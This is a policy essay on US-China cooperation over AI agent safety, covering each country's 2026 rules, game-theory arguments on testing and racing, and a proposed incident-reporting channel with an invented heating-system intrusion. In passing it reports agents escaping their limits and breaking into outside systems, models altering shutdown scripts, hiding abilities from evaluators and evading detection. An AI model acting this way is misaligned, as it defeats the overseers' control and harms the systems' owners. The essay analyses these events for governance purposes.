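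Xiao does not mention that a quiet period would also have to apply to China. Beijing's suspension of its export controls on rare earths, the metals that much high-tech manufacturing depends on, was due to expire on 10 November, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, so China could also threaten to resume its controls. A workable quiet period might cover only the two weeks before a meeting of AI experts and only measures aimed at AI or its supplies, with an exception for emergencies. Washington would lose almost nothing by trying this before the next such meeting, because the November rule would stay in force.

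## Deciding what each country can do alone

A new American restriction can easily disrupt a meeting of experts, but it is unlikely to make China drop a safety rule it adopted for its own reasons. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, expects the most important decisions to be domestic ones like this. He wants each country to make its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. He calls this "AI safety in parallel", and the measures are parallel steps.

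The two governments would still talk to warn each other about new threats, compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities and learn how the other side handles a given risk. Sheehan thinks that each side can often tell from these talks whether the other has thought hard about a problem, even though Americans could not just take a Chinese official's word that his country took a risk "very seriously". For example, an official who can explain why last year's tests missed something has probably run some tests. Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus, and he admits that parallel steps may not be enough.

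His approach requires each country to act without a promise from the other. In 2026, each government wrote rules or guidelines relevant to agents without waiting for the other.

### What China asks of agents

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The guidelines divide decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation and those the agent may make by itself. The user keeps the right to know what the agent decides and has the final say. An agent that found a colleague's password in a mailbox and used it to book a room without anyone's permission would have broken this rule.

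The guidelines are strictest for "sensitive sectors and key industries". In these sectors, regulators decide where companies may use agents and can require companies to register, test or recall a product. For office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely on companies to assess themselves and on platforms to police their users.

According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, China's guidelines on AI agents require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. The translated text only calls for work on tools that would do these things, and many other passages use verbs no stronger than "explore", "study" or "encourage". Most of the document promotes agents, with 19 suggested uses that range from credit checks to court paperwork. The guidelines mainly tell ministries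 what to work on. They contain no penalties, so a company that ignored them could be punished only under some other rule.

National Technical Committee 260, a standards body guided by the Cyberspace Administration, published China's second document on the subject, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September. The framework warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, and that its speed and direction may go beyond what people can foresee and control. It describes models that altered a shutdown script to keep working, models that hid their abilities from evaluators, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. The last description fits what OpenAI's agents did in July, although the framework names no company.

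The framework has an appendix on managing the risks of agents, but nobody has to follow it. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use the framework as a benchmark when they supervise companies. The framework also covers more than most Americans would call safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the framework lists foreign export controls as a risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software.

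China's official warnings about loss of control predate the current talks. According to The Straits Times, the first version of the framework, in 2024, said that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained resources, copied itself and competed with humans for control. In May 2026, a Cyberspace Administration official told reporters that agents' autonomy and wide permissions had already created a risk of losing control over their behaviour. In September, the Ministry of State Security published an article about the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had overrun. The ministry said that a single agent that crosses a line may still be controllable, but that large numbers of agents teaching one another to evade detection breach AI's safety boundaries (Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026)).

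An intelligence service has its own reasons for publicising an American company's failure, so that article is weak evidence of worry about Chinese agents. But The Straits Times reports that in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Although this did not happen at a Chinese company, it shows that Chinese models can do the same kind of thing.

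Many Chinese experts remain calm about the risk of losing control of AI agents. Geopolitechs reports that they think loss-of-control scenarios unrealistically assume agents have unlimited resources and permissions, when people can cap an agent's computing power, spending and access. OpenAI had put limits on its agents in July, and the agents got past them. Caps are a good idea, but somebody has to test whether they work.

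### What the United States asks of agents

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to create a secret test of models' hacking abilities and decide how strong a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. This is voluntary because the order rules out mandatory licensing (Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*).

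The order's section on crime mentions agents directly, instructing the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use them to get data unlawfully for a criminal purpose (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). This covers a gang that sends an agent to rob a bank. It helps much less when an agent strays from its task, since prosecutors may find nobody who meant to break in.

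Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). They also exempted open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026), which is an odd choice for safety because a developer can't recall such a model after releasing it.

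The word "voluntary" is also a little misleading. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the arrangement "soft compliance", because a company can hardly refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security (Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). In June the Commerce Department had already made Anthropic suspend two models. Later that month, Gao reports, OpenAI had to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to partners that officials had individually approved. American developers therefore have few written federal duties, but the government can suddenly give them orders.

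CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. Its tests focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An agent built on a model that passed all those tests could still act outside its assigned task. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose standards are voluntary, so a federal standard for agents would not be binding unless a law or contract referred to it.

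The binding American rules come from the states. California and New York have passed laws that make frontier developers adopt safety frameworks, according to Caixin Global's comparison of the two countries. California's law, SB 53, also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline but doesn't take effect until January 2027.

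Under California's narrow definition of an incident, loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. An agent that took data from a health agency, as one did in Australia, might not have to be reported. The state laws also may not last. According to Gao, OpenAI wants Congress to replace them with a single national standard, while Anthropic opposes that unless the federal law is at least as strong.

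| Rule | Main duty | Who it covers | Mandatory? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's agent guidelines (May 2026) | user has the final say; registration, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors | makers and providers of agents | only where regulators impose duties | no penalties of their own |
| China's Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | identify and manage risks, including those of agents | developers, providers and users | no | regulators may use it as a benchmark |
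| US executive order (June 2026) | give the government up to 30 days with a model before release | developers of the strongest closed models | no | informal pressure |
| CAISI agreements | let federal experts test models | developers that sign | no | none |
| California's SB 53 | adopt a safety framework; report critical incidents | frontier developers | yes | fines of up to $1 million per violation |
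| New York's RAISE Act | adopt a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | large frontier developers | yes, from January 2027 | fines |

Most of these rules apply when a company offers a model or an agent to the public. But the Hugging Face attack, the worst accident of 2026, began inside OpenAI, mostly with an unreleased model. California's law also covers catastrophic risks from models that a developer uses internally. Otherwise, both countries have left the safety of internal use mostly to the developers.

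### How similar the two countries' documents are

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and six colleagues made the most systematic comparison of what the two countries say about AI, in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or kind of rule each discussed. They then rated the two countries' agreement on each subject as "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if it overlapped but differed in important ways, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different views.

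| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | fragile performance; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
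| Weak | privacy | risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

The two countries agreed more about what could go wrong than about what to do. This favors parallel steps, which do not need the same rule in both countries. A common rule on reporting would be harder to write, since disclosure and liability were among the subjects with weak overlap.

The study is already dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. In 2024 the researchers found that American documents discussed models escaping human control far more than Chinese ones did. By September 2026, a Chinese framework described models that resisted shutdown, while the American order concentrated on hacking. The ratings also relied on judgement. Two of the researchers rated each subject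 separately and settled their differences by discussion, without formally measuring how often they had agreed. Similar wording also does not prove similar practice. The Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard and removed the reference from a later one.

### When acting alone is enough

A simple game shows when a country will test its agents without a promise from the other to do the same. Suppose each government decides whether to make its developers test agents before running them. Testing in one country prevents accidents that would have done 6 units of harm to that country and 4 to the other. It also causes delay, which harms only the country that tests. The numbers are made up, and each country's payoff is 0 if neither tests.

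If each country loses 3 from delay and both test, each gets 6 from its own testing and 4 from the other's, for a net gain of 7.

| One country's result | The other tests | The other does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs 3: it tests | 7 | 3 |
| Delay costs 3: it skips testing | 4 | 0 |
| Delay costs 8: it tests | 2 | −2 |
| Delay costs 8: it skips testing | 4 | 0 |

When the loss from delay is 3, a country is better off by 3 if it tests, whatever the other does. Both will test, and a treaty would add nothing. When the loss is 8, a country is better off by 2 if it skips testing, again whatever the other does. Both therefore skip and get 0, though each would get 2 if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Only an agreement helps here, but each side would be tempted to break it, since a country that secretly skips testing while the other tests gets 4. The agreement would therefore need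 some form of verification.

Testing saves the country that does it 6 and the other country 4. A selfish government acting alone ignores the 4, so it will test only if testing costs less than 6. In that range, parallel steps are enough. If testing costs between 6 and 10, the countries need an agreement. Above 10, testing costs more than it saves both countries together, and they would be right to skip it.

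In a real race, how much a country loses by delaying probably depends on what its rival does, because it loses little ground if both slow down. Suppose that a country loses 3 from the delay if both test and 8 if it tests alone. Testing is now the better choice if the other country tests (7 against 4), and skipping is better if it does not (−2 against 0). Neither side needs a binding promise in this case, but each needs good reason to believe that the other is testing. This is the strongest argument for the conversations that Sheehan wants, because they are mainly meant to show each government what the other is already doing.

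### Whether restraint hands China the lead

The usual American objection is that delay is very harmful because China will use the time to get ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before rejecting it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of thinking. The argument assumes that developers could build AGI soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that the rival is racing or soon will be. On these assumptions, a country does best if it races while the other holds back, and worst if it holds back while the other races. The outcomes rank in the same order as in the testing game when the penalty for delay is 8, so each side races.

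Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a race also endangers the winner, which could lose control of a system it built in a hurry or provoke a rival into a preventive war. They doubt that finishing first would bring complete domination. They add that each country's choice affects its rival's, so a government that races because it expects a race may be causing one. Xiao argued similarly from Beijing in May that talk of an "AI race" feeds mistrust and gives developers the wrong incentives (AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

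A person can fully accept the argument for racing to reach AGI first and still support a month of tests before a model is released. The tests mostly delay sales, because the developer can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one.

The history of its executive order is the best evidence that Washington thinks delay is harmful. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness, and that the final version cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30. The change reportedly followed calls to Trump from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Sacks and the executives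 had an interest in a short review, though they did accept 30 days, and nobody has published a measurement of the harm a 90-day review would have done.

China's experience suggests that regulation holds developers back less. Sheehan notes that over four years China built the world's most detailed AI rules, including mandatory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. Under those rules, Chinese developers got within months of the American leaders. However, the early rules mostly controlled online information, and a censorship check is very different from testing whether an agent can break out of a network. Nobody knows how fast the same companies would have moved without any rules.

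Some precautions set a developer back so little that the race hardly affects whether to take them. If OpenAI had stopped its hacking test after the June alarm, it would have lost some test results. For measures like this, and for short tests before release, the game in which delay lowers the payoff by 3 fits the evidence better.

Two of the three known victims of OpenAI's agents in 2026 were in Germany and Australia, which counts against this conclusion. If most of the damage from an American agent is abroad, testing prevents less harm to the United States than the game assumes, and the country has less reason to act alone. It would still bear some of the harm through lawsuits and angry allies, and the next victim could be American.

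### The labs' calls to slow down

The leading American labs have asked for delays much longer than a month of tests. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, as did Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

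That wait would delay research itself, so a lab that waited alone would fall behind the others. Each lab may well prefer that all of them wait, but none wants to wait alone. This is the game in which delay reduces the payoff by 8, and it would explain why companies that are free to slow down today are asking for a law instead. An American law could solve the problem among American labs, but it would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba.

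Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies write the rules to suit themselves. He has a point, since a leading lab gains from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Trump had earlier dismissed warnings of doom to protect the American lead, while China's state-run Global Times called Anthropic's appeals a "Cold War" tactic, according to headlines in The Straits Times. The American government has reason to suspect a plan in which only American labs wait, because China would catch up, while the Chinese government has reason to suspect one in which both countries' labs wait, because the Americans would stay ahead.

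Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, argues that both countries should slow down and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly. She cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. An agreement to slow down would only have to cover the few developers near the frontier in both countries. It would also have to give each government some way to notice if the other's labs had not slowed down, which parallel steps taken by each country on its own cannot do.

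### Safety methods worth sharing

Sharing a good safety method can make an agreement unnecessary. If a Chinese lab learned from an American one how to test agents faster, its loss from delay might fall from 8 to 5, and testing would then be in its own interest. But the lesson might also help it build more capable agents. Sheehan suggests weighing the two effects. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would want even an adversary to adopt it.

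Nobody can measure safety as a percentage, so the test works only as a rough guide. It also misses gains that appear later. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives examples. Developers often train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, which can make it more careful, or more loyal to whatever its owner believes, including Communist Party ideology. Research into what happens inside a model is meant to make it more trustworthy, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs, which a developer needs when export controls keep it short of chips.

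The best-known case of sharing safety technology with an enemy is the permissive action link, developed for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. It is a lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming the weapon. It protects everyone against a thief or an officer acting on his own, without increasing the weapon's range or explosive power. According to RAND, the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union, and earlier contact between the two countries' experts made this easier. The United States had no such history with China or Pakistan, which made sharing with them harder.

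American officials also worried that if Pakistan trusted the locks on its nuclear weapons, it might keep them closer to launch, which could increase the overall danger. RAND sees the same problem with AI, since China might use more reliable systems in more dangerous places, including the military. This is a weak reason to withhold help with civilian agents, because China will probably use them in such places with or without American advice. Its government already wants agents and similar products to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027, and its May guidelines propose using them to run power grids and respond to disasters. The worry is more serious for weapons, because without American help, China might leave an unreliable system in the laboratory.

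The agent controls most like a nuclear lock are outside the model. They include a strict list of permissions, a test network with no route to the internet, an alarm that stops a run, and a log that the agent cannot alter. None of these makes an agent better at hacking. But unlike a nuclear weapon, an agent can look for ways around its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did, so whoever shares such a control will have to keep sharing what goes wrong with it.

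RAND considers non-technical subjects, such as how to manage risks or run a reporting system, safer still. Americans could learn from China here too, because all three Chinese AI regulations that existed in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American methods on their own eventually, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter.

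A two-way exchange would also be easier for Beijing to accept. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, supports exchanging methods of evaluating models but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into an American assessment system, according to AI Safety in China. In return for American accounts of agents' escapes, Chinese regulators could describe what companies include in and leave out of mandatory incident reports. Xiao also proposes joint or parallel exercises. In a parallel exercise, each government would rehearse the same accident at home with its own officials, and the two would then compare whom they called and how long it took, without having to show each other a model.

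## Building a channel for reporting AI incidents

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents but have published no rules for using it. Officials who rehearse an AI accident at home will eventually reach the step where they have to call the other country, and nobody outside the two governments knows who would answer.

### What the governments have agreed

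In New York on 20 September, Bessent called the American proposal a "notification mechanism" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). On 24 September, a New York Times reporter asked Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, whether Beijing had agreed to an emergency line. Guo referred him to an earlier statement on the trade talks and suggested asking the department in charge, which he did not name (Yicai, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？*, 2026). China did not confirm the channel until 26 September (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

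Bessent said in his 10 November speech that either nation should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The phrase "its models" is troublesome because if a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American bank, Beijing could reasonably answer that it neither ran the agent nor knew about it.

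A week later, on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify the main terms. Public accounts of the meeting did not specify them either.

| Question | Public position after Shenzhen |
|---|---|
| Is the channel open? | both governments agreed to establish it; no announcement of an opening |
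| What should a government report? | "AI incidents" (China), "SI incidents" (White House), "serious" ones (Bessent) |
| Who answers? | no office named |
| How fast must a notice go out? | "promptly", according to Bessent; no deadline |
| What must the receiver do? | nothing stated |

Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI industry. She therefore evaluates it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary practice that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. Vague terms are a serious fault in such a measure. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and cited by EconoTimes, argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to send a notice and no shared understanding of how to respond to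 one, so either could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

### Earlier lines that worked and failed

Berkowitz noted that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments opened the hotline in August 1963. They chose a teleprinter because people on a telephone answer in haste and interpreters make mistakes. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line every hour with harmless passages from books.

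In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, in the eastern Mediterranean. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading there were only going to investigate. Soviet ships in the area could see the aircraft but not why they were coming. Similarly, a government whose computers are under attack by a stray AI agent can see the attack but not the reason for it.

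The United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear risk reduction centres in 1988, one in each capital. Their staff work around the clock and exchange standard forms, mostly about missile launches and the movement of weapons limited by treaties. Most of these messages are routine, and handling them keeps the staff in practice. Under the New START treaty alone, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices. When Russia suspended that treaty in 2023, it stopped sending those notices but said it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The AI channel is currently one item on a list of summit results that trade officials negotiated. A short agreement of its own would give it a better chance of surviving a trade dispute.

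In 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin extended this system to cyber incidents. They set up a telephone line between senior security officials and agreed to send cyber notices through the nuclear centres. On 31 October 2016, the United States used the centres to warn Russia about interference in the American presidential election. Russia received the message but admitted nothing. A channel built to explain accidents can do little about a deliberate act except ensure that the other side receives the complaint.

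The American record of crisis communication with China is worse. According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. American officials phoned for hours before anyone would discuss the incident. The usual explanation is that no Chinese official wanted to speak before the leadership had decided what to say.

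The two defence ministries set up their own telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart. Beijing declined, and later said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for talking. Better staffing might have helped in 2001, but it would not have helped in 2023, because Beijing was refusing in protest.

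Beijing has no general objection to sending notices, though. In September 2024 it told Washington in advance that it would test a long-range missile over the Pacific. A minister who takes a rival's call during a dispute may look weak at home, but hardly anyone will hear about a form sent between duty officers. This is a good reason to build the AI channel around written notices and keep phone calls for questions about them.

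### What to report

The American proposal of September applies to incidents that bear on national security, which only the sender can judge. A duty officer with incomplete information will also hesitate to declare a national-security event. The incident in which an agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics service would probably not have met this standard.

A threshold works better if an engineer can check it. The two governments could base a simple scale on whether an agent has entered a computer in the other country without permission, whether the agent is still running, and whether the computer belongs to a hospital, a bank, a utility or the armed forces.

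| Level | Event | First notice |
|---|---|---|
| Red | an agent is active in the other country's systems and its operator cannot stop it, or it has entered health, finance, power, heating, water or military systems | within 2 hours |
| Amber | an agent entered any other system there, and its operator has stopped it | within 24 hours |
| Green | an agent escaped from a test but stayed at home, or failed in a new way that the other country's developers may also meet | in a monthly summary |

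Xiao proposes communication on a wider range of events, including unexpected behaviour by frontier models and newly found vulnerabilities. These belong in the monthly summary or in the separate notices about patched flaws. Models do unexpected things every day, and AI now finds thousands of software flaws. If they all trigger the same alert, staff will learn to ignore it.

The country whose company operates the agent, or whose territory holds the computers, should be responsible for reporting an incident, wherever the model came from. If a Chinese company's agent causes an incident while running on rented chips in Thailand, Beijing would send the notice. If unknown people use a downloaded model in an attack, neither government may know at first. Whichever learns of it first should tell the other, and the model's home country could help analyse what the agent did.

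### Connecting companies to governments

Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and safety specialists have most of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments have the authority to handle a national crisis. In July, the people who could work out what OpenAI's agents had done were at OpenAI, and none of them could speak to Beijing for the United States. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed system lacked private-sector involvement.

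A warning has to pass from an engineer to the company's managers, then to the home government, the foreign government and the victim. It can be delayed overnight at every step, as happened in Australia, where OpenAI's warning sat unread in a public inbox. Each developer of frontier agents therefore needs a direct line to its government's incident desk and a duty officer who may use it without waiting for the lawyers. OpenAI has called for governments and the operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Those channels would help warnings reach victims, but OpenAI and its competitors also need a way to report their own failures.

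A company could also warn a foreign victim directly, which is often the fastest way. But a Chinese utility that gets an email from an unfamiliar company in San Francisco, asking it to change its passwords, would have good reason to suspect a trick. The American desk could confirm to the Chinese desk that the warning is real.

In the United States, the State Department's nuclear centre already has officers on duty at all hours and routinely sends forms, but it would need AI engineers. The federal agencies that test models and defend civilian networks have some of these engineers. The Treasury negotiated the channel, but handling computer incidents at night is not its job. In China, the Foreign Ministry has the authority to speak to Washington, while the Cyberspace Administration and the national cyber emergency centre know more about the technology. Chinese intelligence can see reports that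 reach the emergency centre, so Washington should write every notice assuming that Chinese spies will read it, and Beijing should assume that the NSA will read its notices.

The desk can be small. A week has 168 hours, so filling one seat at all times takes at least four people working 40 hours each, or five or six allowing for holidays. With one seat for a duty officer who reads both languages and one for an AI engineer, each country would need 10 to 12 people. Xiao suggests starting even smaller, with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies that would grow into a fuller system.

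The duty officer must be allowed to send a first notice without asking a minister. Otherwise, the government with more to explain is likely to stay silent, as happened in 2001.

### How fast, and with what evidence

The American state laws set reporting deadlines of between 24 hours and 15 days, which is too slow when an incident has stopped another country's water pumps. China sets shorter deadlines for network operators. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cyber incident within one hour, and most other network operators must do so within four.

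When the countdown to a reporting deadline starts matters more than how long it lasts. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in, so even a two-hour deadline would have been useless if the countdown had started only when the company was sure. It should start when a developer has good reason to suspect that its agent is inside someone else's system. Some first notices will then be wrong, so the sender needs to be able to correct or withdraw them without penalty.

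A first notice should give the times, the addresses of the computers the agent used, the systems it entered and whether it has stopped. The receiver can compare the addresses with the victim's records within minutes. If they match, the notice is at least about the right event.

The sender could add a cryptographic hash of the agent's logs, as Anthropic did for its unfixed flaws. If Washington later shows Beijing the logs, Beijing can use the hash to detect any change made since the first notice. The hash does not prove that the logs were genuine to begin with, but anyone who wanted to present an attack as an accident would have to forge a convincing record before sending the notice, and could not change it later to fit what the victim found.

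### Answering, asking and testing

The receiving desk should acknowledge a notice within half an hour, warn the victim and report back what the victim sees. Acknowledging a notice would not mean accepting its explanation. For the first 24 hours, each government could also promise to take only defensive steps, such as blocking addresses and disconnecting machines. Neither would lose much by waiting, since working out who is behind a cyberattack usually takes far longer than a day.

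Bessent's description covers only alerts from the country whose model caused the incident. But the victim may well notice first, as Hugging Face did, so the channel also has to carry questions such as "We see an intrusion from these addresses. Is it yours?" The desk that receives such a question would send the addresses to its country's developers and cloud companies and ask them to check their records.

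It would then answer "yes," "not yet known," or "no." A "no" should come with a list of the companies that have checked, since an honest denial can still be wrong.

Harjani doubts that the two countries will use the channel effectively, and nobody will know until they try. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for starting early. The desks could exchange one test form a day at an unannounced hour and record how long each reply takes. Twice a year they could work through an invented incident at night or during a public holiday. Then, if political leaders ordered a desk to stop answering, the other side would find out from a missed test instead of during an emergency.

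### An invented incident

Suppose a company in Seattle has 40 agents collecting figures on winter heating for a client. At 02:10 Beijing time on a January night, one of them finds a maintenance page belonging to a heating company in Shenyang, in north-east China. The page still accepts the manufacturer's original password. The agent logs in and saves the password in notes that all 40 agents share, and five others use it. One of those five changes a setting to download data faster. The server then stops collecting readings from three pumping stations.

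| Beijing time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 03:10 | The control room notices that the readings have stopped. The heat is still on, but it is −20°C outside and nobody can see the pressure in the pipes. The company sends crews to the stations. |
| 04:10 | Technicians find logins from four American addresses and report them to the national cyber emergency centre. |
| 05:10 | The Chinese desk sends the addresses to Washington and asks whose they are. The American desk acknowledges the question and forwards the addresses to developers and cloud companies. |
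| 06:10 | A cloud company recognises its customer in Seattle. The customer's duty officer stops all 40 agents at 06:25. |
| 07:20 | The American desk sends its first notice. |
| 08:10 | The heating company has changed the password and restored the readings. |
| 11:10 | Beijing asks whether the agents could have closed valves. An engineer from Seattle joins a call and says that they could have opened the page that controls the valves, but did not. |
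| 16:10 | Washington confirms that no American agency ordered the intrusion. |
| 02:10, next day | A second notice corrects the number of agents from six to seven. |

The first notice might read as follows.

| Field | Notice 1, 07:20 Beijing time |
|---|---|
| Level | Red: heating system |
| Event | AI agents operated by a US company entered a heating company's server in Shenyang without permission |
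| Period | 02:10 to 06:25 |
| Addresses | the four in your question of 05:10 |
| Agents involved | six; the number may change |
| Still active? | no; the company has stopped all 40 agents in this run |
| Known effect | one agent changed how the server collects readings |
| Action for you | change the maintenance password and restore the collection settings |
| Intent | the company reports no instruction to enter this server; we are checking with US government agencies |
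| Not yet known | whether the agents copied data or left files behind |
| Log record | hash computed at 06:50, attached |
| Next message | by 13:20 |

The notice leaves out the model's name, the client and how the agents found the page, none of which Beijing needs to keep the pipes from freezing.

The hardest sentence to write is the one denying intent. A duty officer at the State Department does not know about secret American cyber operations, and the agencies that run them will not give him a list, so he can only ask whether he may send the denial. In this scenario, he gets permission nine hours after the first notice. If an agency had asked him to leave the denial out, Beijing would have noticed the omission.

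The incident also ends well because the agents ran on an American cloud service that could identify its customer. If someone had run an open-weight model on a network of hijacked home computers, the American desk might have been able to report by 07:20 only that several companies had checked their records and found nothing.

### What a notice is worth

Should the Chinese desk believe the notice? Suppose that before hearing from Washington, Beijing puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%, and that Washington would report 80% of accidents but falsely report only 20% of attacks as accidents. These figures are illustrative because nobody has the data to estimate the real ones.

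Out of 100 such incidents, 70 would be accidents and 30 would be attacks.

| | Accidents | Attacks | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington sends a notice | 56 | 6 | 6 of 62, about 10% |
| Washington stays silent | 14 | 24 | 24 of 38, about 63% |

The calculation for a notice, using Bayes' rule, is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 10%.

A notice is useful here because an innocent party is four times as likely as an attacker to send one. If attackers also sent a notice 80% of the time, 24 of the 80 notices would come from attackers. The chance of an attack would stay at 30% whether or not Beijing received a notice, so Beijing would learn nothing about intent from the channel.

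A notice is more convincing if it includes evidence an attacker would not want to hand over. Suppose every honest sender can list all the machines its agents entered, but only two of the six dishonest senders would do so, because the victim could use the list to remove their agents from its network. The chance of an attack after a notice with a full list is then 2 in 58, or about 3%.

The channel can also do harm. Suppose Beijing would retaliate whenever it thought an attack more likely than not. Without a channel, it would always put the chance of an attack at 30% and would never retaliate. With one, it would retaliate in all 38 cases of silence, 14 of which would be accidents. A government that retaliates when it puts the chance at 20% or more would do so in all 100 cases without a channel, including 70 accidents. With a channel, it would wrongly retaliate for only 14. So the channel helps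 most when a government is quick to retaliate, and it can cause a more patient one to retaliate by mistake.

This danger shrinks if the receiver takes into account how slowly developers discover their own accidents. If companies notice only half of the accidents that Washington would otherwise report, Washington reports 28 accidents instead of 56. Beijing then receives no notice for 42 accidents and 24 attacks, so the chance that an unreported incident is an attack is about 36%, not much higher than Beijing's initial estimate of 30%. The events of 2026 suggest that slow discovery is the more realistic assumption for the first days after an incident.

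### False notices, secrets and silence

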